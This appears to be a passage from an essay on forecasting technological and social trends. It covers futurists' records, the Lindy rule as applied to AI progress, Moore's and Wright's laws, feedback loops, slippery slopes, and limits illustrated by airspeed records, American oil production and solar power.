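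These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a tested system, had one for sale or was using one experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti also deleted caveats from the original forecasts and did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast. They contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. That study required the event to happen within 30% of the stated time, so a forecast for 20 years ahead had to come true between years 14 and 26. Much of the gap between 76% and 14% may come from that rule alone.

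A comparison within one study is more informative, because the same people scored everything by the same rules. Kott and Perconti found an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and armour. An earlier study by Richard Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than 50% in all other fields. Albright suggested that computing already had a sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, so forecasters could simply extend it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *Technology Review* had forecast breakthroughs poorly, and suggests that watching components that have been improving rapidly for decades might work better than watching for new science.

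Two 2022 essays reached opposite conclusions about famous futurists. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead. Its last column counts every ambiguous case as a failure, which is harsher than Karnofsky's own reading.

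| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate, ambiguous as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have reached Mars by 2014, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record, less so by Clarke's, and hardly at all by that of Heinlein, who got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky concluded that casual guesses about the distant future come true often enough that careful ones deserve attention. He also accepts that past forecasters were too confident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener got about 45% of their predictions right in their book *The Year 2000*, but one reader thought they had been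 90–95% sure of them.

The programmer Dan Luu (2022) assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and Patrick Dixon's at 10%. He also scored the economist Bryan Caplan, who got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who made rash ones. Hit rates are therefore not very informative without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

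Scorers disagree about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. Luu's 7% figure comes from a list of predictions that others had cited as 86% correct. Karnofsky mentions two further assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, but for 2019, wrong predictions outnumbered right ones by almost three to one.

Luu's explanation for the failures is more useful here than his percentages. Kurzweil assumed exponential or even faster growth in nearly everything and rounded up the evidence to fit. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, with no sign of acceleration. The better forecasters on Luu's list knew their subjects in depth and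 had learned from earlier mistakes, but he picked them from memory and warns that this may have biased the comparison.

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated exponentials, with much better results. They measured each technology's own rate, forecast no more than 20 years ahead and stated how large they expected their errors to be. Kurzweil's record is evidence against extending a curve that the data do not show, but much weaker evidence against modest extrapolation.

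*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated cumulative risk, the chance that something would happen at least once by a given date. Even a rare event has a substantial cumulative risk over a long period. If a border has a 1% chance of moving each year, the chance that it moves at least once is 5% over 5 years, 10% over 10 and 22% over 25. A forecast of no change is therefore good over a short period but becomes less reliable as the period gets longer.

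Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expert knowledge of a slow process is therefore sometimes a reason to depart from the base rate, and a forecaster should check whether experts in that field have ever predicted more accurately than the base rate.

### The Lindy rule

A forecaster who has no comparable cases and doesn't know what is causing a trend may still know how long it has lasted. The *Lindy rule* is the default guess that such a trend will continue for about as long as it already has.

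In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument that leads to this rule. Suppose you come across a process at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over, *f*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the process has an age of *A* years, its whole life is *A*/*f* years. It will last at least *t* more years if *A*/*f* is at least *A* + *t*, which means that *f* is at most *A*/(*A* + *t*). Since *f* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of this is simply

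*A*/(*A* + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *A* gives one half, which is the Lindy rule.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, explains the idea with geysers. A visitor should not expect a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt within the hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

Alexander replies to people who dismiss AI forecasts because every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that it does, but thinks the best way to predict when is to understand the process, and that anyone who claims not to understand it should use the Lindy rule. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. By the Lindy rule, the chance that it would last at least two more years was 7/(7+2), or 78%. The same formula gives the chances for longer periods.

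| Further years | Chance that a seven-year-old trend lasts that long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 14 | 33% |
| 63 | 10% |

Alexander describes seven more years as what to expect "on average", but seven is the median, and the mean is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future moment, and the total up to time *t* is *A* ln(1 + *t*/*A*), which grows without limit. If something else limits the trend to another 100 years, the mean for AI is 19 years, and with a limit of 1,000 years it is 35. An average that depends so much on an arbitrary limit is no use for planning, so the median or the chance of reaching a particular date is a better figure to quote.

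The rule is also easier to apply to a claim about size when the claim is stated in doublings. If a quantity has doubled *a* times at a steady rate, the chance that it will double *n* more times at that rate is *a*/(*a* + *n*). For something that has grown 2% a year for a century, the chance of another thousand years at that rate is 2.9/(2.9 + 29), or about 9%. For a quantity made of physical objects, 9% may be far too high.

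### Three objections

Researchers tend to study trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known how it would end. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs rose. For decades, experts had underestimated its costs in the United States by a factor of about three. The reported forecast errors therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and are likely to be too small for one that has only improved so far.

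The bias is probably not large enough to overturn the result. Of the 13 technologies that failed the test, only crude oil and nuclear power had rising costs; the costs of the others fell too slowly or too erratically to pass. Nagy and colleagues included every technology with adequate data, whether or not it had improved, and they too found that costs could be forecast. But they could only use products that people had made and recorded for at least ten years, which leaves out inventions that failed early.

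Selection affects the Lindy rule differently. The formula already accounts for how long a trend has lasted, but its estimate will be biased if people tend to notice trends at a particular stage of their lives. Luu says that Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop. If trends usually become famous only in the last quarter of their lives, *f* is usually at least 0.75 for a famous trend, which then has at most a third of its present age left. Nobody knows whether that is typical, but the possibility is a reason to shorten the estimate for a trend that is already widely discussed.

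The start date is also open to dispute. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, which would lower the chance of an end within two years only slightly, from 22% to 18%. Dating the current pattern from 2024 would raise the chance to 50%, and dating it from 1956, when AI research got its name, would lower it to 3%.

The Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn co-founded, gives the example of a country that grew by 2% a year for a long time and then by 6% for the past decade. Over the next thirty years, its economy would grow to 1.8 times its current size at the old rate and 5.7 times at the new one. Stating the trend exactly before applying the rule avoids confusing the two rates. If the claim is that 6% growth will continue, the trend is ten years old, however long the country had been growing before that. A forecaster who counts the earlier years as evidence has to forecast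 the slower rate.

Finally, knowledge of what causes a trend should override the Lindy rule, which is designed for cases where we don't know the cause. Under the rule, a trend becomes less likely to end soon as it gets older, but a trend approaching a ceiling becomes more likely to end soon. If the share of a country's people who can read has risen for 200 years and reached 98%, the rule gives an even chance of 200 more years of increase, which is absurd with only two percentage points left to gain. The rule can also fail without an obvious ceiling. A pattern in world population that had held for two thousand years broke within years of its publication. The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976, after about seventy years of progress in flight. Alexander himself says that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted that halt, because the engines were near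 their limit and no country would pay for a better kind.

So he accepts the objection, but he argues that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level should either produce a model of AI progress or explain why they reject the Lindy rule. That is a fair demand, but it also applies to people who expect the trend to continue for decades, since under the rule a seven-year-old trend has only a one-in-four chance of lasting another 21 years.

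Forecasters can also know something about a trend's cause without knowing enough to predict whether the trend will continue. The Hudson Institute argues that experts often underestimate innovation because they can see the limits of the methods in use but can't list the methods that nobody has invented yet. Luu describes Kurzweil making the opposite mistake. Around 2000, semiconductor engineers widely expected the recent burst of faster-than-exponential progress in chips to end, but Kurzweil looked at the curve and predicted that it would go on.

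## Finding what drives the trend and whether it can go on doing so

The *driver* of a trend is the process that produces the trend, together with the inputs that process uses up. A population grows because births outnumber deaths, and the extra people need food and land. Solar panels get cheaper partly because engineers improve them, and someone has to pay the engineers. A forecaster who relies only on fitted curves and base rates can't see when an input is about to run short, because both leave the inputs out.

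### Steady progress from a growing effort

For more than forty years after 1971, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping up this steady pace took more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

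In their 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the output divided by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of it bought equipment. Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year with continuous compounding.

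| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of chip density | 35% | 35% |
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Every measure shows a large fall, but the size depends on whose research is counted. It ranges from a factor of 8 on the narrowest measure of the whole industry to a factor of 352 when only Intel and AMD are counted. The larger figure is probably misleading, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, and much of the later rise in spending reflects the company's own growth.

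Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been roughly stable or has declined. They also found falling research productivity for crop yields, for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

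A *Must-Read* comment from the economics think tank Equitable Growth calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings of a chip's density, the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Needing 18 or 25 times as many people to achieve that hardly seems like failure. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But that is the right question for anyone predicting that an exponential trend will continue.

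### How long the input can keep growing

An input often has a more obvious limit than the output. Nobody knows how dense a chip can be, but the number of chip researchers cannot exceed the number of workers. Suppose a field employs one worker in a thousand, the total workforce is constant, and the field needs 6.8% more researchers every year. It would need the entire workforce after about 105 years. If it can never employ more than one worker in a hundred, it will reach that limit in about 35 years.

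The trend may continue even after the input stops. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because the industry did so much research that it used up the easier ideas. If so, doing less research would also slow the fall in productivity.

Some rough algebra shows what this would mean. Let *A* be chip density and *S* research effort, both equal to 1 today, and suppose that density grows at a rate of 35% × *S*/*A*ᵇ, where *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For growth to stay at 35% while *S* rises by 6.8% a year, *A*ᵇ must rise by 6.8% a year too, so *b* is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. If the industry now freezes its research effort at today's level, density after *t* years is

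*A* = (1 + 0.068*t*)⁵·¹.

After 20 years, density would be about 80 times today's level, compared with about 1,000 times under the old trend. It would then be doubling about every five years. A forecaster who expects the input to level off should therefore predict a long slowdown here, rather than a continuation of the old trend or a sudden halt.

### Time or experience

People can also agree on a trend and disagree about its driver. The general form of Moore's law relates falling costs to time, while Wright's law relates them to total production. Nagy and colleagues describe progress under Moore's law as inexorable, because it depends on time and not on anything a company or government could control. The usual interpretation of Wright's law is that people learn by making things, so progress depends on how much they make.

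The two laws give the same forecast while total production grows at a steady rate, as it usually has, but their forecasts differ when that rate changes. A hypothetical battery costs $100. Manufacturers have made one million of them, the total is growing by 20% a year, and the cost is falling by 10% a year. The table shows the cost ten years later, with continuous compounding.

| What happens to production | Total made after 10 years | Cost if time is the driver | Cost if experience is the driver |
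|---|---|---|---|
| The total keeps growing 20% a year | 7.4 million | $37 | $37 |
| Yearly output stays at today's level | 3 million | $37 | $58 |
| Production stops | 1 million | $37 | $100 |
| The total grows 40% a year | 55 million | $37 | $14 |

All the past data could come from the first row, in which case curve fitting could not show which column is right. A government deciding whether to subsidise batteries needs to know, because the subsidy lowers costs only if experience matters.

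In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and production shot up and then fell. Total production to date therefore tracked the passage of time much less closely than usual, which makes it easier to separate their effects on costs. Ford, for example, was making 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, but the hours of labour needed for each car kept falling.

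That example can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, because the total number of cars kept rising as the years passed. Lafond and colleagues compared many products, using 152 monthly series on labour productivity and the change in unit cost of more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. If that split held for the imaginary battery, it would cost about $46 after ten years of flat production, or about $61 if production stopped for those ten years.

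Products varied widely around the average, however, and an earlier study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped rising when output was cut. "Experience" here also includes anything that tends to grow with production, such as research on the product. The wartime data can show that making more of a product lowers its cost, but not exactly why.

### Feedback

The war was so useful because causes run both ways in peacetime. Experience makes a product cheaper, a lower price attracts more buyers, and more sales mean more experience. This is *reinforcing feedback*, in which a change produces more of the same change. In *balancing feedback*, a change produces effects that counteract it. As batteries spread, for instance, fewer people still need one, and manufacturers may bid up the price of lithium.

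Most trends involve both kinds of loop, so finding a reinforcing loop does not show that growth will continue. That depends on how strong the loop is, which a forecaster can estimate by multiplying the strengths of its links. In the battery example, if experience is the only driver, a 1% rise in total production lowers the cost by about 0.5%. If a 1% price cut raises yearly sales by 2%, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Yearly sales then grow in step with total production, as exponential growth requires. The next table assumes that sales depend only on price and that the price falls as fast as the cost.

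| Extra sales from a 1% price cut | Strength of the loop | Total made after 4 years | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.0 million | 14% a year |
| 2% | 1 | 2.2 million | 20% a year |
| 4% | 2 | 5 million | 100% a year |

A loop with a strength below 1 still pushes production up, but the percentage growth rate declines. With a strength of exactly 2, production follows the hyperbolic curve, and in this example the formula reaches infinity after five years. No factory can produce an infinite amount, so some balancing effect must weaken the loop first.

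If the growth rate falls as the quantity rises, balancing effects are probably stronger than reinforcing ones. But the growth rate may not fall noticeably until late, so it is better to estimate each link separately, at the predicted level. A price cut that doubles sales when one household in fifty owns a battery may have almost no effect when nine in ten do.

Chips had a loop of this sort too. People found more uses for better chips, and the sales paid for more research. On the figures above, the industry had to increase its research by about 0.2% for every 1% gain in density to keep the growth rate steady, and it did so for over forty years. The same kind of calculation applies to any product that helps people develop its successor, such as AI systems that speed up AI research.

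### When the trend is made of choices

Laws, customs and institutions change because people decide to change them, so the driver of such a trend is whatever keeps people choosing the same direction. Hanson asks anyone who predicts a bad result to say which complication his simple models leave out.

A *coordination problem* arises when each person gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off if all of them take it. Suppose ten crews share a fishery. An extra net earns its owner $1,000 but reduces future catches by $3,000, a loss the ten crews share equally. The owner bears only $300 of that loss and gains $700 overall, so every crew buys a net, and each ends up $2,000 worse off.

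A *commitment problem* arises when people would do better if they could bind themselves in advance. A government may announce that it will never rescue a failing bank, but when a large bank fails, a rescue may be the best choice available. Bankers who foresee this take bigger risks, which makes the next rescue larger.

*Myopia* means giving too little weight to the future. A city council that postpones repairs to its water pipes saves a little money each year, until the pipes burst under a later council.

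Identifying the problem also helps with the forecast by suggesting what could end the trend. A catch limit that the crews can enforce would stop the race for nets, but it would not help with the water pipes.

### How one step can lead to the next

Slippery slopes are a good test of Hanson's demand. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines one as a case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. He accepts that this would rarely happen if voters were fully rational and had unlimited time and "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that supporters of either extreme prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme.

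In one of his examples, 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition, and 30% want cameras with it. The moderates can vote with one side to install the cameras and then with the other to keep face recognition out. This closely resembles Hanson's simple world, where each step can be judged by itself.

Volokh then changes the voters' preferences. Now 20% oppose all cameras on principle, 20% would like cameras without face recognition or permanently archived recordings, and 60% would like cameras with both. But 30% of each pro-camera group think cameras cost too much. A proposal needs about 55% of the vote to pass.

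| Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Install cameras with face recognition and archives | 42% |
| Install cameras only | 56% |
| Add face recognition and archives to cameras already installed | 60% |

The full surveillance system would fail if someone proposed it at the start, but it passes in two steps, starting with plain cameras, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The second step passes because the city has already paid for the cameras, so people who objected to the expense now want to get their money's worth. The moderates who voted for plain cameras helped bring about the result they most dislike.

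This is partly a commitment problem. The moderates could safely support the cameras if the other voters could bind themselves not to add face recognition. Volokh suggests ways to do this, such as creating a constitutional right that forbids the second step or deliberately buying cameras that don't work with the software. But 60% of the voters like the final result. A change can go a long way because most people want it to, and a forecaster who required evidence of a failure would then reject a correct forecast.

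Several of his other mechanisms don't fit Hanson's three problems well.

| Mechanism | Why one step makes the next likelier | Nearest of Hanson's three |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | The first step pays for equipment or information that the next one needs | Commitment |
| Tolerance of small changes | Voters have little time to think about each minor step | Myopia |
| Political power | The first step changes who votes or lobbies | None |
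| Momentum | A victory makes a movement look stronger to legislators | None |
| Changed attitudes | People take the existence of a law as evidence that its reasoning is sound | None |

Volokh illustrates political power by imagining that half of all voters own guns. Among the owners, 80% oppose a handgun ban, and 75% of the other voters favour one, so the ban would lose with 47.5% of the vote. The legislature then requires costly safety training for new buyers, which many existing owners accept because it does not affect them. As owners die or move away, fewer new owners replace them. Once owners are only 40% of voters, the same ban has 53% support. No voter has to change their mind or act short-sightedly, since the later voters are different people.

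Hanson introduced his three problems with "such as", so he may be asking only for some specific mechanism. If he meant that every slope must involve one of the three, his demand is too strict. Volokh also asks for a specific mechanism. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both because a register would make confiscation easier to carry out. He also warns that a first step can make the next one less likely, for instance by satisfying a public that wanted something done.

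His voting figures are invented, so they show that these slopes are possible but not that they are common. A forecaster also needs to ask whether the mechanism can work more than once. Paying for the cameras removes one obstacle to face recognition, but not the next obstacle to some further kind of surveillance. A law that shrinks the group opposed to it can keep working, because each new restriction may shrink the group again. Predicting a very large change from small steps usually requires a mechanism that repeats, or a series of different ones.

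### Trends whose cause nobody knows

Some forecasts rest on a pattern with no agreed cause. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on *Sigmoids behaving badly*, proposed a test for these that he calls counterfactual resiliency. The forecaster looks for plausible changes to history that would alter the past pattern, and so the forecast, but leave the real outcome the same. Changes that would alter the outcome but not the pattern also count. If such changes are easy to find, the pattern probably has no dependable connection with the outcome.

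Armstrong applied the test to a model of Hanson's in which human brain growth, hunting, farming and industry were successive eras, each with faster growth than the last. The timing and growth rates of past eras imply another jump in the growth rate within about three centuries of the industrial revolution, after which the economy would double every week or two. Hanson thinks only brain emulations or AI could plausibly cause this.

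Those dates could easily have been different. A worse climate could have delayed farming for a very long time, while better crops and more animals suitable for domestication could have brought it forward. The model would then predict a different date for brain emulations, although crops have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to scan a brain. The outcome could also easily have been different. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice, and emulations might have arrived in the 1960s or 70s with all the earlier dates unchanged. Armstrong concluded that the model fails in both cases.

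Moore's law held up much better under this kind of test. He imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light. None of these changes clearly broke the pattern, which had already continued through several changes of technology.

Readers raised good objections. One asked who decides whether an alternative history is plausible, since the whole argument could come down to one person's imagination. Armstrong had suggested that ancient Greece could have industrialised, and another reader answered that Greece had steam engines and mathematicians but lacked what mattered, such as Britain's cheap coal. A third pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a far longer time without it. That makes the date look less accidental,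 and Armstrong agreed that it would strengthen Hanson's model. (The end of the last ice age is one possible common cause, though readers disagreed about it.)

Others thought the comparison was unfair because Moore's law had about 25 doublings behind it and Hanson's model had only four eras, so the difference might come simply from the amount of data. In a later discussion, a reader argued that separate local causes for each era do not rule out a shared one.

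Armstrong defended the test as useful even when it doesn't refute a model. Anyone who rejects an imagined history has to say why it could not have happened, which shifts the argument from patterns to causes.

The result for Moore's law shows a more serious weakness, which is that a trend can pass the test because people don't know its cause. Armstrong admits that some small change might have derailed Moore's law and that we just don't know which. He did not try holding research effort at its 1971 level. Going by the figures from Bloom and colleagues, and under the same assumptions as the freeze described earlier, chip density would then have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three millionfold. Armstrong came close to this in the discussion, when he mentioned some evidence that communist countries' own computer industries had not kept to Moore's law.

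## Listing the factors that limit large changes

The driver of a trend explains why it continues, but not what limits it will meet as it grows. People must already have dealt with any limits below today's level for the trend to have come this far. The remaining limits lie above that level, so a large change meets more of them than a small one does, and the risks compound. If each doubling has a 10% chance of meeting a limit that nobody can get round, the chance of completing ten doublings in a row is only about 35%.

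Spare capacity can also absorb a small change but not a large one. A town can probably manage with its existing reservoir if it grows by 5%, but it will need a new one if it grows tenfold.

### Six kinds of limit

Some limits stop a trend completely and others only slow it down, so it helps to sort them by how they work.

The simplest limit is a hard ceiling or floor. Someone whose mind wanders for 40% of the day can keep halving that figure, but can't cut it by more than 40 percentage points in total.

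An input can also run out. Physicist Tom Murphy's *Ruthless extrapolation* (Resilience, 2012) describes the copper mines at Kennecott, Alaska. Prospectors found ore there in 1900, some of it 70% copper, whereas most ore mined today is less than 1% copper. The railway opened in 1911, output peaked in 1916, and by 1938 the miners had used up the deposit.

Sometimes nothing runs out, but each unit of progress requires more resources than the last, as in research on computer chips. The same is true of aircraft speed. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it is drag multiplied by speed, so flying twice as fast through the same air takes about eight times the power.

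A fourth kind of limit is a slow complement, which is something a product needs to be useful but that improves more slowly than the product. Suppose a trip from London to New York takes seven hours in the air and a total of four hours on the ground. A plane that flies twice as fast cuts the trip from 11 hours to 7.5. Even if the flight were instant, the four hours on the ground would remain, so no improvement in aircraft could make the whole trip three times as fast.

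Hanson's examples of software and brains illustrate a fifth kind of limit, in which the parts depend on one another so much that a large change means redesigning the whole. A programmer can change a button's colour without looking at the rest of the program. But many old programs stored years as two digits, and before the year 2000 their owners had to check every part that used a date. Brains are even harder to redesign, because nobody can start again from scratch, and eliminating mind-wandering might damage other abilities that use the same brain network.

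Finally, people and institutions often resist a change more as it grows, because more of them notice it or are harmed by it. Hanson thought it implausible that one firm would take over the whole economy. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that one firm taking over an industry would be bad enough, especially a critical one. Both can be right, because resistance might stop a firm from taking over the whole economy but come far too late to stop it from taking over a critical industry such as the railways.

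### Four questions about each limit

Almost any trend has a long list of possible limits, and most of them will not matter by the date in the forecast. Four questions help to pick out the ones that will:

1. At what level does the limit bind?
2. When will the trend reach that level?
3. Can anyone get round the limit?
4. Would anyone pay to do so?

A rough estimate of the ceiling is often good enough if growth is fast. When a quantity doubles every ten years, a ceiling twice as high as expected lets growth continue for only ten more years. Errors in the estimate matter much more when growth is linear. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 2 a year reaches 200 after 50 years, but takes 150 years to reach 400.

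The last two questions are easy to confuse. Engineers can say whether there is a way around a limit, but whether anyone will use it depends on how much the next step is worth to buyers.

### Airspeed

The official airspeed record rose for seventy years and then stopped.

| Year | Record (mph) | Aircraft | Average gain per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 26 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | |
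| 1939 | 469 | Messerschmitt Me 209, with a propeller | 14 |
| 1955 | 822 | F-100C Super Sabre, a jet | 22 |
| 1965 | 2,070 | Lockheed YF-12A, a jet | 129 |
| 1976 | 2,193 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, a jet | 11 |
| 2026 | 2,193 | None faster | 0 |

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* dates the change of pace to 1956, when a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by 310 mph in one flight. At the earlier average of 16 mph a year, that increase would have taken 19 years. A forecaster in 1965 who extended the recent rate of 129 mph a year would have expected a record of about 10,000 mph by now. Extending the earlier rate from 1955 gives about 1,960 mph, which is much closer to the actual record, though partly by luck.

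Each type of engine had its own limit. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017 a modified wartime fighter flew at 532 mph, the fastest any piston-engined plane has flown straight and level. That is only 13% faster than the 1939 record.

For jets, heat became a serious problem. Air gets hotter when a fast aircraft brings it to rest. If *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and *M* is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, the air at the nose reaches about

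*T*(1 + 0.2*M*²).

High in the atmosphere, *T* is about 217. The Blackbird set its record at about 3.3 times the speed of sound, which gives a temperature of roughly 420°C. At twice that speed, the formula gives about 1,850°C, which is above the melting point of the Blackbird's titanium (under 1,700°C).

Engineers did find ways round this. The X-15, a rocket plane, carried a pilot at 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA craft reached 6,755 mph in 2004. Neither qualified for the official record, because larger aircraft launched both in mid-air, but they show that much faster flight was physically possible.

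Flying faster also becomes less economical as speed rises. If an airline keeps halving the time of a seven-hour flight, the first halving saves 3.5 hours, the second 1.75 hours and the third less than an hour. Under the simple rule that drag rises with the square of speed, each halving also quadruples the energy the trip takes. The extra energy spent per hour saved therefore rises eightfold each time. Real aircraft can reduce the penalty by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but they can't remove it.

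Resilience reports that Atlantic crossings by air got faster by 5.7% a year until Concorde made the trip in just over three hours. At that rate, the crossing would have taken 19 minutes by 2012, but Concorde was too expensive to run, and passengers went back to slower planes. Military buyers also lost interest in faster planes because satellites could take photographs without risking a pilot. The US Air Force retired its last Blackbird spy planes in 1998 without a faster replacement.

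### American oil

Hubbert's forecast for American oil was more precise than his forecast for the world. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) started from the fact that a country's oil production begins at zero and must return to zero. On a graph of yearly production, the area under the curve is the total amount the country ever produces. A good estimate of that total therefore tightly limits the shapes the curve can take.

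He put the total for the United States at 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already pumped 52.5 billion. At the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion barrels a year, the rest would last 40 years. But an oilfield's output declines slowly as it empties, so production had to peak long before the oil ran out. The curve he drew peaked in about 1965.

Hubbert then asked what would happen if his estimate was 50 billion barrels too low, an amount equal to eight East Texas oilfields. That much oil would last another 21 years at the 1955 production rate, but adding it to the estimate delayed the predicted peak only until about 1970.

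| | Forecast, 150 billion in total | Forecast, 200 billion in total | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | about 1965 | about 1970 | 1970, then a higher one in 2019 |
| Barrels ever produced | 150 billion | 200 billion | 239 billion by 2021 |
| Production in 2019 | under 0.35 billion | under 0.75 billion | 4.5 billion |

Hubbert's forecast was very good for half a century. U.S. oil production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* gives his forecast as around 3 billion. Production then declined for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing then let companies extract oil from shale and other rock that it could barely flow through, and by 2018 production had passed its 1970 peak.

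Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that Hubbert's method was flawed from the start. Hubbert himself wrote that production could pass through several peaks, and he described how it had done so in Illinois. Early prospectors there relied on surface geology and found most of the oil detectable that way within about five years. Production then fell for decades, until companies began exploring with seismographs in 1937. The second peak, in 1940, was about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew only one for the whole country. Ohio, his example of a rise followed by a long decline, also passed its 1890s peak in 2019.

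Deming is right about the single curve, but he goes too far in saying it had little or no predictive value. Someone who used it in 1956 to plan for the next fifty years would have known roughly when American oil production would start to fall, which few people in the industry expected. The date was robust because it hardly depended on the total, so the 1970 peak was poor evidence that Hubbert had the total right.

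His limit included only the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time. He did consider ways round it. He thought that better recovery from old fields would make the decline gentler without moving the peak much, and he listed another 1,000 billion barrels in American oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. He missed the method that worked, which was fracturing a different kind of rock to extract liquid oil. But there was always likely to be demand for a way round the limit, because falling production at home left Americans paying for imports, and oil prices quadrupled after the Arab embargo of 1973.

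### Solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, underestimated the growth of solar power for about two decades, the opposite of the airspeed forecaster's mistake. According to Energy Bulletin, the agency predicted in 2000 that the world would have a total of 18 gigawatts of solar panels by 2020. Well before then, the world was installing about that much in a single year.

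*IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (pv magazine, 2018) reported that yearly solar additions fell to 90 gigawatts by 2035 in the International Energy Agency's main scenario for 2018. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 in pv magazine and found that most had underestimated solar. Even in the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly additions peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040.

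| Forecast | Additions forecast (GW a year) | Additions so far (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | 90 by 2035 | 593 in 2024 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022 | at most 657, in 2040 | 634 to 664 in 2025 |
| BloombergNEF, early 2025 | 753 in 2026 | 556 expected in 2026 |

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook* examines why the agency's projections were too low. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then drew a nearly flat line from there. Its main scenario assumed that governments would keep and renew their existing policies, so it was not a pure forecast, and some of the error came from governments doing more. But Koomey concluded that the agency was treating policy as the main driver of growth, perhaps the only one, and leaving out the effect of experience on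 cost.

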